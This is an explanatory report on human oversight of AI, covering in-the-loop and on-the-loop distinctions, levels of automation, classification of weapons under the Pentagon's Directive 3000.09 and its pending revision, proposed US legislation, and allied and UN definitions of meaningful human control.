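# Human oversight of AI in military and enterprise use: definitions and risk classification

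## What human oversight of AI means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people authorise, supervise, correct, stop or review an AI system. A loan officer exercises oversight by signing off each refusal a scoring program proposes, a commander by setting the area a drone may search, and an auditor by reviewing last month's automated decisions. Lawmakers, defence ministries and companies all ask for human oversight, but they mean different things by it and often do not specify what the overseer must be able to do.

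*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system in a specific task and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. By its account, oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, two terms that policy documents tend to use loosely. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves decisions and is more than a formality, and effective when that part tangibly improves outcomes.

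Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "human oversight" more strictly. They reserve the term for someone who stands outside the decision process, is prepared to monitor it and can step in. They consider an official whose signature the process needs in order to run to be part of the process. The broad sense is more useful for comparing rules, since a compulsory signature and a supervisor with a stop button are alternative ways to address the same problem. But they are right to warn that a person can click "approve" all day without overseeing anything.

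### Judgment, control, supervision and responsibility

A bank might use an AI system to block suspicious card payments, with an analyst on duty. Supervision is watching what the system blocks. Control is the power to intervene by releasing a payment or switching the system off. Judgment is the analyst's own view of whether a payment is fraudulent, based on the evidence rather than the system's decision. Responsibility is having to answer for the harm when a wrongly blocked payment leaves a customer abroad without money.

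In practice, human oversight can involve control or judgment without the other, and the EDPS gives examples. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers controlled the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's rating, so they may have exercised little judgment. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could offer judgment but had no control over how the regulator applied the algorithm.

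Responsibility is the easiest of the four to assign on paper. Gaube and colleagues consider the most serious failure to be making people answerable for harm they cannot prevent, an arrangement that looks like human control from outside. In the opposite failure, nobody is answerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. People were denied food there, contrary to a constitutional commitment, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. The same work applies two tests of meaningful control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires that behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it.

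Other conditions concern the individual overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four, taken from earlier work: causal power over the system, access to the knowledge needed to assess it, self-control, and fitting intentions. Even when the system's controls work, an exhausted analyst can lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on clearing alerts quickly can lack fitting intentions.

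### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where the human stands when the system acts. The bank can illustrate all of them.

With a *human in the loop*, the bank's system flags a payment and proposes a block, which takes effect only if an analyst approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system blocks payments by itself, even when the analyst is away, but an analyst who is watching can lift a block in time for the sale to go through. With a *human out of the loop*, the system refuses the payment within a fraction of a second, and the customer leaves the shop before anyone at the bank could have reviewed the decision.

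Baum and Laux distinguish the first two by the human's causal role. A human in the loop is a gate, without which the process produces no result, while a human on the loop is a switch, which can redirect a process that runs by default. The distinction does not depend on how closely the person watches. An analyst who studies every block and lets every one stand is still on the loop, because the blocks would have happened anyway.

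Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the action. If a system freezes a suspicious payment immediately and then waits for an analyst to refuse it permanently, the human is in the loop for the refusal but not for the freeze, which matters more to a customer trying to pay in a shop. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than the driver could react. A vendor who describes a whole product as having "a human in the loop" therefore leaves unclear which actions need human approval.

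The three phrases do not necessarily run from safest to most dangerous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but also as the slowest, and as one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can make that approval meaningless. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. They concede that watching is also hard, because it demands sustained vigilance from someone who has little to do.

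### Oversight before, during and after the action

Nobody watches the version of the bank's system that refuses payments instantly, but people may still have shaped how it behaves. At the design stage, engineers choose which data it uses and whether it has an off switch. At authorisation, a manager approves it for card payments below a certain sum and sets how suspicious a payment must look before the system refuses it. During operation, an analyst could watch the system, though in this version nobody does. In later review, an auditor samples past refusals, and the bank adjusts the threshold or retrains the system. The fact that nobody watched a refusal therefore doesn't mean that nobody authorised it.

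Baum and Laux count authorisation in advance as a real form of human correction only if it concerns a system in service and a specific setting, and if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They regard a choice that nobody can revisit as merely part of the design. By that test, a manager who set the refusal threshold two years ago and cannot change it is not overseeing the system now.

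The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential, because it is the last chance to act before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux expect that chance to shrink with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to correct each action, but limits set beforehand can still constrain them. The two positions are compatible. If an action is irreversible and nobody can react in time, oversight has to depend entirely on the design and the authorisation.

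Gaube and colleagues illustrate the later stages with a hospital example. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance, and eventually retrains the system. A compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. Only the radiologist can help the patient whose report is wrong. Baum and Laux nonetheless extend "on the loop" to cover periodic review and limits set in advance. The narrower use, in which someone can intervene before the effect occurs, is better for setting controls because it distinguishes an analyst who can still correct a payment from an auditor who can only prevent errors in later ones.

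### Two older scales of automation

Engineers defined levels for dividing work between people and computers long before current AI systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the then-popular view that a system was either automated or not. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) tabulates the ten-level version, which is roughly as follows.

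| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything unaided |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation once the human approves |
| 6 | The computer leaves the human limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports |
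| 8 | The computer acts and reports only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer selects and acts without regard to the human |

A mechanical arm taking a nut off a bolt underwater illustrates levels 4 to 7. At level 4, the computer suggests a grip and the operator works the arm. At level 5, the arm moves when the operator presses a button. At level 6, it moves unless the operator presses a button to stop it within, say, ten seconds. At level 7, the arm removes the nut and the operator learns of it afterward.

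Baum and Laux point out that between levels 5 and 6 the human moves from being in the loop, where the system needs their approval to act, to being on the loop, where they can only stop it. Levels 7 to 10 differ in what the human is told after the system acts. They don't cover whether anyone can still undo the action, which matters a great deal when one system refuses payments and another fires missiles. Cummings notes that the scale mainly records who has authority over the final decision, and that its makers never meant it as a rigid design standard. A level number is useful shorthand, but it does not establish which level a function should have.

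The second scale, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, when a hospital uses a tool to look for bleeding in head scans, staff run the scanner, the tool marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, a doctor decides on the diagnosis, and others carry out the treatment. Automation is high at the analysis stage and low at the decision stage, a difference that a single number for the whole arrangement would not show.

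By the time a person makes a decision, software has already chosen what to highlight and how to rank it. Many developers describe their products as mere support because a person makes the decision, but that alone doesn't show how little the software influenced it. The EDPS therefore advises that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat and oversee it as if it were operating autonomously.

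### Two meanings of "enterprise"

In commerce, "enterprise" refers to business in general, so enterprise AI is whatever companies use to run their affairs. Inside a defence ministry the word refers to the administrative side of the house, as opposed to fighting and intelligence. A chart in the Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from a research centre at the Wharton business school, divides American military work along this line. Command, combat and intelligence are "mission" functions. Infrastructure, logistics and administration are "enterprise" functions. (Officials sometimes use "defense enterprise" for the entire department, as in a directive that Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes. That sense is no help in sorting anything.)

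The US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, used a similar division in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. In that memorandum the Department of War (2026) sorted seven leading projects into three areas:

- **Warfighting:** Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
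- **Intelligence:** Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, where it used to take years. Project Grant concerns deterrence.
- **Enterprise:** GenAI.mil gives leading commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for administrative workflows.

The three areas group the seven projects by purpose, not by risk. The unclassified text does not assign a level of human control to any project. It emphasizes speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

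Such labels can also mislead in borderline cases. The Mack Institute's chart lists jam-resistant communications under infrastructure, which puts them on the enterprise side, although troops under fire may depend on them. Routine supply is also enterprise work, but delivering ammunition to a unit in contact with the enemy is not.

### Why the function is the unit to classify

The same language model can draft a memo and rank targets. The Mack Institute's chart puts the same broad kinds of generative AI on both sides of its line, with uses that range from drafting policy to assessing threats. The Department of War strategy gives staff at all classification levels general-purpose models through an enterprise project, while its Agent Network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Risk therefore has to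 be classified for each AI function, meaning one AI system doing one task in one setting, rather than for the model as a whole.

Another reason to classify AI by function is that models change quickly. The strategy calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so a classification tied to a model would soon go out of date. Ranking targets remains the same function whichever model does it. The model still affects how well the function is performed, and a new one can fail in ways that its overseers have not learned to spot. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore treats a system update as a reason to re-evaluate the oversight arrangements.

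### The order of work

Classifying a function starts with describing what the system receives, what it produces, who or what acts on the output, how quickly, and whether anyone can reverse the result. For example, "refuses card payments at the till, instantly, with review the next day" is specific enough to classify, while "fraud detection" is too vague.

The binding rules come next because they apply even when the risk score is low. A law may forbid the function or require a minimum level of human control. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons with autonomy, but this standard does not require a person to approve each strike. A bank's payment system is subject to civilian law.

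The classifier then rates the risk that remains after the rules are applied and chooses controls to match. The EDPS wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, with lighter arrangements for low-risk processing. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, its checklist calls for more than one person to check each case independently. It also provides for operators to be able to halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

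The last step is to test whether the chosen control works. One method on the EDPS checklist is to add simulated anomalies to the operators' cases, where this can't harm anyone, and record how accurately and quickly they respond. If the results are poor, operators may need more time per case, better information on the screen or a different control. The system itself may also be at fault. If it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises against putting it into service until its developers have fixed it.

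## Classifying a weapon under the Pentagon's autonomy directive

Classifying an American weapon starts with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, called the 2023 version the first major update since 2012 in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) thought it revised the policy without radically changing it.

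Every weapon the directive covers must meet standards for design, testing and training. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before development and again before use. Classifying a weapon mostly involves determining whether it needs those approvals.

### What the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The force they apply need not be lethal, or even kinetic (involving physical impact), so a weapon that disables electronics can be in scope. The weapon also need not contain modern AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, point out in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the autonomy in many existing weapons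 comes from older techniques.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms (however autonomous), unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion covers a large amount of military AI, from payroll software to decision-support systems that recommend targets to a commander.

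A system's exclusion from the directive does not indicate its level of risk. The directive covers an armed drone whose operator must choose every shot, but not a program that could cut off a city's electricity. Anyone classifying an excluded system has to look for other rules.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which can engage targets without a person's approval even though a human on the loop can override them.

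A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. On its own, it may find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

The classification depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a missile against the six tanks crossing a certain bridge has selected the targets. If the operator instead sends it to look for any tank of a given model in a valley, the missile selects the targets, even though a human chose the valley and the model.

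A weapon's classification depends on how the military plans to use it as well as on what it can do. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and nobody can guarantee that the seeker will find the right one. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a weapon has both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, the department treats it as autonomous when deciding whether it needs senior review.

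Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum that depends on both the technology and its users' choices, though people treat it as a yes-or-no property. They trace part of the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to the difference between "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's own term. They are probably right about the spectrum, but an official deciding whether a weapon needs extra review still needs a cutoff, and target selection is at least something the official can investigate.

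### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

The directive's central standard requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to autonomous ones, including those that need no senior review.

The directive sets several design requirements that make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its interface must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and understand the technology and its data sources. The weapon also needs protection against tampering and cyberattack.

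Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If developers change the system after its initial operational testing, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. This is important because an enemy who discovers how to fool a target-recognition program will keep doing it until it is fixed.

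The directive's definition of "failure" covers human error, jamming and decoys as well as software bugs. The department must minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department does not have to reduce the risk to the near-zero level of a weapon that never fires. The directive does not specify how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

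The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review that training. They must also have lawyers review each weapon. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. A commander who wants to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously generally needs senior approval, even though its developers did not need it.

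### The flow chart for senior review

The directive contains a flow chart for weapons that someone has proposed for formal development or fielding. It comes down to four questions, and one "yes" is enough to send the weapon through the ordinary acquisition process without senior review:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, with no substantial change since, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
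2. Does it defend installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)?
3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against materiel?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? A radio beam that stalls a vehicle's engine would be a likely example.

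If every answer is "no", three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

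Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that adequate tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, developers must demonstrate that the interface, training and tactics allow appropriate judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Monitoring must also be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon.

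"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever acquisition route it took, and the definition expressly includes prototypes. So a weapon that a service sends to a war zone needs the second review even if the service calls it an experiment.

The 2023 reissue added an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and helps the senior officials consider the case. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group gathers information and the senior reviewers still make the decision.

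The under secretary for acquisition has to make sure that the department's guidance requires a written record of why an exempt weapon needs no senior review. Staff should make that record before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector checking somebody else's classification should ask for the record first, because it shows which exemption the program relied on and how it expected the weapon to be used.

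An approved weapon that is later modified needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial. Deciding this may be the hardest judgment in the process for a weapon whose developers update its software often.

Finally, in cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The waiver clause does not mention the human-judgment standard or the duties to test the weapon and conduct a legal review. On a plain reading, all three still apply, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that they are met.

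### Four weapons on the chart

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy radar truck and fires a missile that homes in on it. The pilot may be unable to call the missile back, but it engages only the target the pilot selected. If the missile has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It still has to meet all the standards for design, testing and training.

The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a defensive gun used on warships since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes. When it does this, it selects its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon. It is exempt under the second question if an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed ship, and it fires at materiel, such as incoming missiles, in an attack that leaves little time to respond.

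The exemption covers only supervised weapons, which the directive defines as those whose operator can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". With a gun this fast, the operator probably can't assess the first shot, but can stop the gun from continuing to fire or keep it switched off while friendly aircraft are near. The limits on what the gun may shoot at, and when, seem to improve safety more than the operator's ability to react quickly.

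The third weapon is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A commander sets the area and the type of vehicle to look for, and the munition picks the vehicle. It has no earlier approval, does not merely defend a base, ship or vehicle, and uses lethal force, so all four answers are "no" and it needs approval before development and again before fielding. Giving an operator a live video feed and an abort button would not change that, because supervision exempts a weapon only when the weapon is also defensive and aimed at materiel. The directive does not prohibit the munition, and the officials may well approve it.

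The fourth is a cyber weapon, such as a program that spreads through an enemy network and chooses which servers to disable. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the chart does not apply to this program, even though it is autonomous in the ordinary sense. A classifier who skipped the scope check might reach the fourth question, answer that the program uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and record an exemption from a review that never applied. No review is required either way, but the record would wrongly suggest that the directive's testing and training duties cover the program.

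Small changes to these weapons can alter the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The pilot steers the missile by hand onto the truck | Outside the directive |
| The missile looks for any truck of that model in an area | Autonomous, needs senior review |
| The ship's gun works with nobody able to stop it | Loses its exemption, needs senior review |
| The navy wants the gun to select people as targets | Loses its exemption, needs senior review |
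| The gun defends a crewless vessel on operations, under supervision | Exempt under the third question |
| An operator selects the loitering munition's target, and it has no other mode | Semi-autonomous, needs no senior review |
| The department approves the munition, then gives it a substantially different set of targets | Needs new senior reviews |

### No human in the loop, and no rule for all military AI

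Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, though officials and commentators often claim it does. Senior officials must approve the loitering munition, for example, but after that no one has to approve each strike. The confusion may come from the word "approval", since officials do give it, but months or years before the weapon selects a target.

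In the same War on the Rocks article, Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon made the opposite mistake and believed the 2012 version of the directive banned autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the directive only determines when a weapon needs additional scrutiny, and does not ban or permit any particular type. Believing in a ban may lead an engineer to abandon a lawful design. Members of the public who think the directive requires a human in the loop are relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

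In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 reissue, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blamed some of the confusion about the directive on loose vocabulary. A 2021 Pentagon memo on AI ethics, for example, referred to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that neither the directive nor any other policy defined. A reader could easily take the term to cover both office software and missiles.

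The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it is commonly mistaken for the Pentagon's rulebook for AI in general. It incorporates the department's AI ethical principles only for AI inside those weapons. If a system suggests targets and a person passes them to a separate weapon crew, the directive applies to the crew's weapon but not to the system that suggested the targets.

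### What counts as "appropriate"

The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and neither could show that the other was wrong. An outside critic who thinks that a weapon allows too little human judgment also can't point to the amount it should have allowed.

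Defenders of the directive's wording reply that no fixed level of human judgment would suit every weapon. A ship's gun would fire too late to stop a missile if a person had to approve each shot, so the rule for it can require only that a person be able to intervene. That standard would be far too weak for a planned strike on a building, where a commander may have hours to check who is inside.

This is a good argument against a single rule but a weaker one against having any definition, because the department could set different minimums for different situations. The exemptions already do roughly this by distinguishing defence from attack, materiel from people, and supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. The department could go further and require, for instance, that a person approve each target whenever there is time and civilians may be nearby.

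The meaning of "appropriate" depends heavily on who applies it. Three senior officials must be satisfied that a new attack weapon that selects its own targets meets the standard, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons. For a semi-autonomous missile or an exempt gun, the service makes the judgment through the ordinary acquisition process. That may be sensible for familiar weapons, but it means the undefined standard gets less scrutiny from senior officials in most cases.

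### Update the definitions or extend them?

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on the legal site Just Security in July 2026, Noah Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. He says the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a gap, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The earlier CSIS analysis had reached a similar view of the 2012 directive. It found that the directive needed updates but not a broad rewrite, if only because one of the under secretary positions the directive named no longer existed.

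There is good reason to keep the directive's core test of who selects the target. The test applies whether a weapon uses radar rules from the 1980s or a neural network from this year, so new technology does not automatically make it obsolete. But it can mislead in borderline cases. If software picks out twenty vehicles and an operator approves them all with one click after a few seconds, the operator has formally selected the targets. The weapons that strike them can then count as semi-autonomous, even though the software may have made every choice that mattered.

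In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a bigger change. They argue that the software directing many drones may select the targets, though people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone that delivers the explosive. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition would bring a fully automated command system under the directive even if each drone only carried out its orders.

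Their proposal leaves unclear which systems the directive would cover. The definition keeps the old test of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention, which a tool that only recommends targets would not meet. But they also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include recommendation software, and perhaps the program that routes ammunition. Reviewers would need to know which of the two standards to apply. The paper also uses its terms loosely. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

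The narrow version is more workable. It closes a real gap, since a command system that selects and attacks targets with no human involved should face at least as much scrutiny as a single loitering munition. The broad version would send three busy officials so many programs that they could hardly examine any of them properly.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary of war to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum specifies little about the content of the update, which must respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of faster AI adoption, secure supply, and accountability to the law. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor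 a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

That definition allows for a human on the loop, and possibly for someone who reviews results only afterward. It does not require anyone to approve a strike. The memorandum neither repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor orders the Pentagon to drop it.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary a week later, concerned that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The concern about testing seems well founded. Much of the current directive's practical effect comes from its testing requirements, and a revision could weaken them without changing its well-known phrase about human judgment.

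The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a revised directive. In mid-October, Horowitz and Kahn's article for the Council on Foreign Relations still linked to the January 2023 text as the Pentagon's policy. An unpublished revision may exist. Until the department publishes one, the 2023 text is the version to classify against, though anyone relying on it should first check the department's directives website.

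### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished marking up on 10 June 2026, would put the human-judgment standard and the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The main effect would be that the Pentagon could no longer change them by itself, as it can when they are set only by directive. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

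The draft would add detail to the standard by requiring weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement, with fail-safes that enable manual control. Weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help anyone investigating a mistaken strike find out why the weapon chose its target.

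The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reviewers can learn from near misses before anybody dies. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have a legal duty to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. That duty won't achieve much if the office has too few testers, and the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

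The draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

For the loitering munition, the supervision clause could matter most. The present directive allows officials to approve a weapon that selects targets beyond radio contact. Depending on its exact wording, a statute requiring supervision and a means of termination might prohibit such a weapon, or might allow it if it has controls that work only while the radio link does. Horowitz and Kahn are unenthusiastic about the approach. They say the draft contains dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", and see it as an example of how misunderstandings about AI and weapons have already affected policy.

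Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), goes further. It would require the department to identify a commander as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, regardless of how much the AI contributed. That commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", and would have to conduct an independent review before the weapon used force against previously unauthorised targets or materially expanded its area.

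Schiff's HALO Act would also restrict uncrewed weapons that lose contact or have only a degraded link. They could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but could not select and engage new ones. The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule and only lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. This restriction conflicts with the military case for autonomy. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

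The HALO Act's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need work because they overlap. The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select *and* engage targets by itself, whereas the bill would use "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the bill would make a missile autonomous even if it only identifies a tank and then waits for the operator's choice. But the bill also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets, so the missile would fall into both categories.

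The Senate sent the HALO Act to the Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. The committee's draft mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It is unclear whether the December 2026 compromise text of the defence bill keeps the committee's provisions on autonomous weapons, so it is not safe to classify a weapon on the assumption that these provisions are or will become law.

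## How other governments and the UN talks define human control of weapons

Suppose a commander launches a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a set area over the next two hours. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, but nobody has to approve each strike. Other governments and campaigners describe the human role differently, as do the diplomats who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons. Most of their definitions could allow this drone in some circumstances. They differ mainly over what the commander must know before launch and whether anyone must be able to stop the drone afterwards.

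### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in its rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024). An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, cites it alongside the ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". A commander can be involved only by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, so this policy can be less strict than "meaningful human control" sounds. "Oversight" suggests that somebody keeps watching, but the phrase doesn't specify how closely.

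NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A commander could meet the responsibility requirement even for a drone that nobody can call back.

Australia's published doctrine does not choose between its allies' formulas. Its March 2026 policy on military AI requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but does not turn these into a standard for a commander authorising a strike. According to The Cove's article, Australians deployed with allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. In the article's opening scenario, an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike has to ask a lawyer over the radio whether they are operating to the ally's standard or their own.

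The article proposes that Australia publish a matrix with a procedural standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. These standards would give a word like "appropriate" a specific meaning, but the article does not say what they should be.

It also calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings" because they rest on the same law of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect. A strike that breaks these rules is illegal under every formula. The disagreement is about how much human involvement it takes to follow these rules.

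### Meaningful human control

Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". The coalition Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control. Its *Statement on Box V* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component. For example, a commander using a drone would need to know roughly what it would identify as a tank and what it does when it can't clearly classify an object, such as a self-propelled gun or a large tractor, but wouldn't need to read its source code.

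A paper by the German parliament's research service, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), sets out five criteria for meaningful or effective control: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with a chance to step in, effective means of intervention, and attributable responsibility. If all five are compulsory, a drone that loses its radio link does not meet the standard, but if they are factors to weigh against each other, a small area and a short flight might make up for the missing link.

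The governments that hold this position are hard to count. The Cove's article says that 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement of September 2025. But the passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) are about the states' readiness to negotiate from the Chair's draft. A year later, more than 70 states had taken roughly that view. These states are better counted as supporters of negotiation than of one definition.

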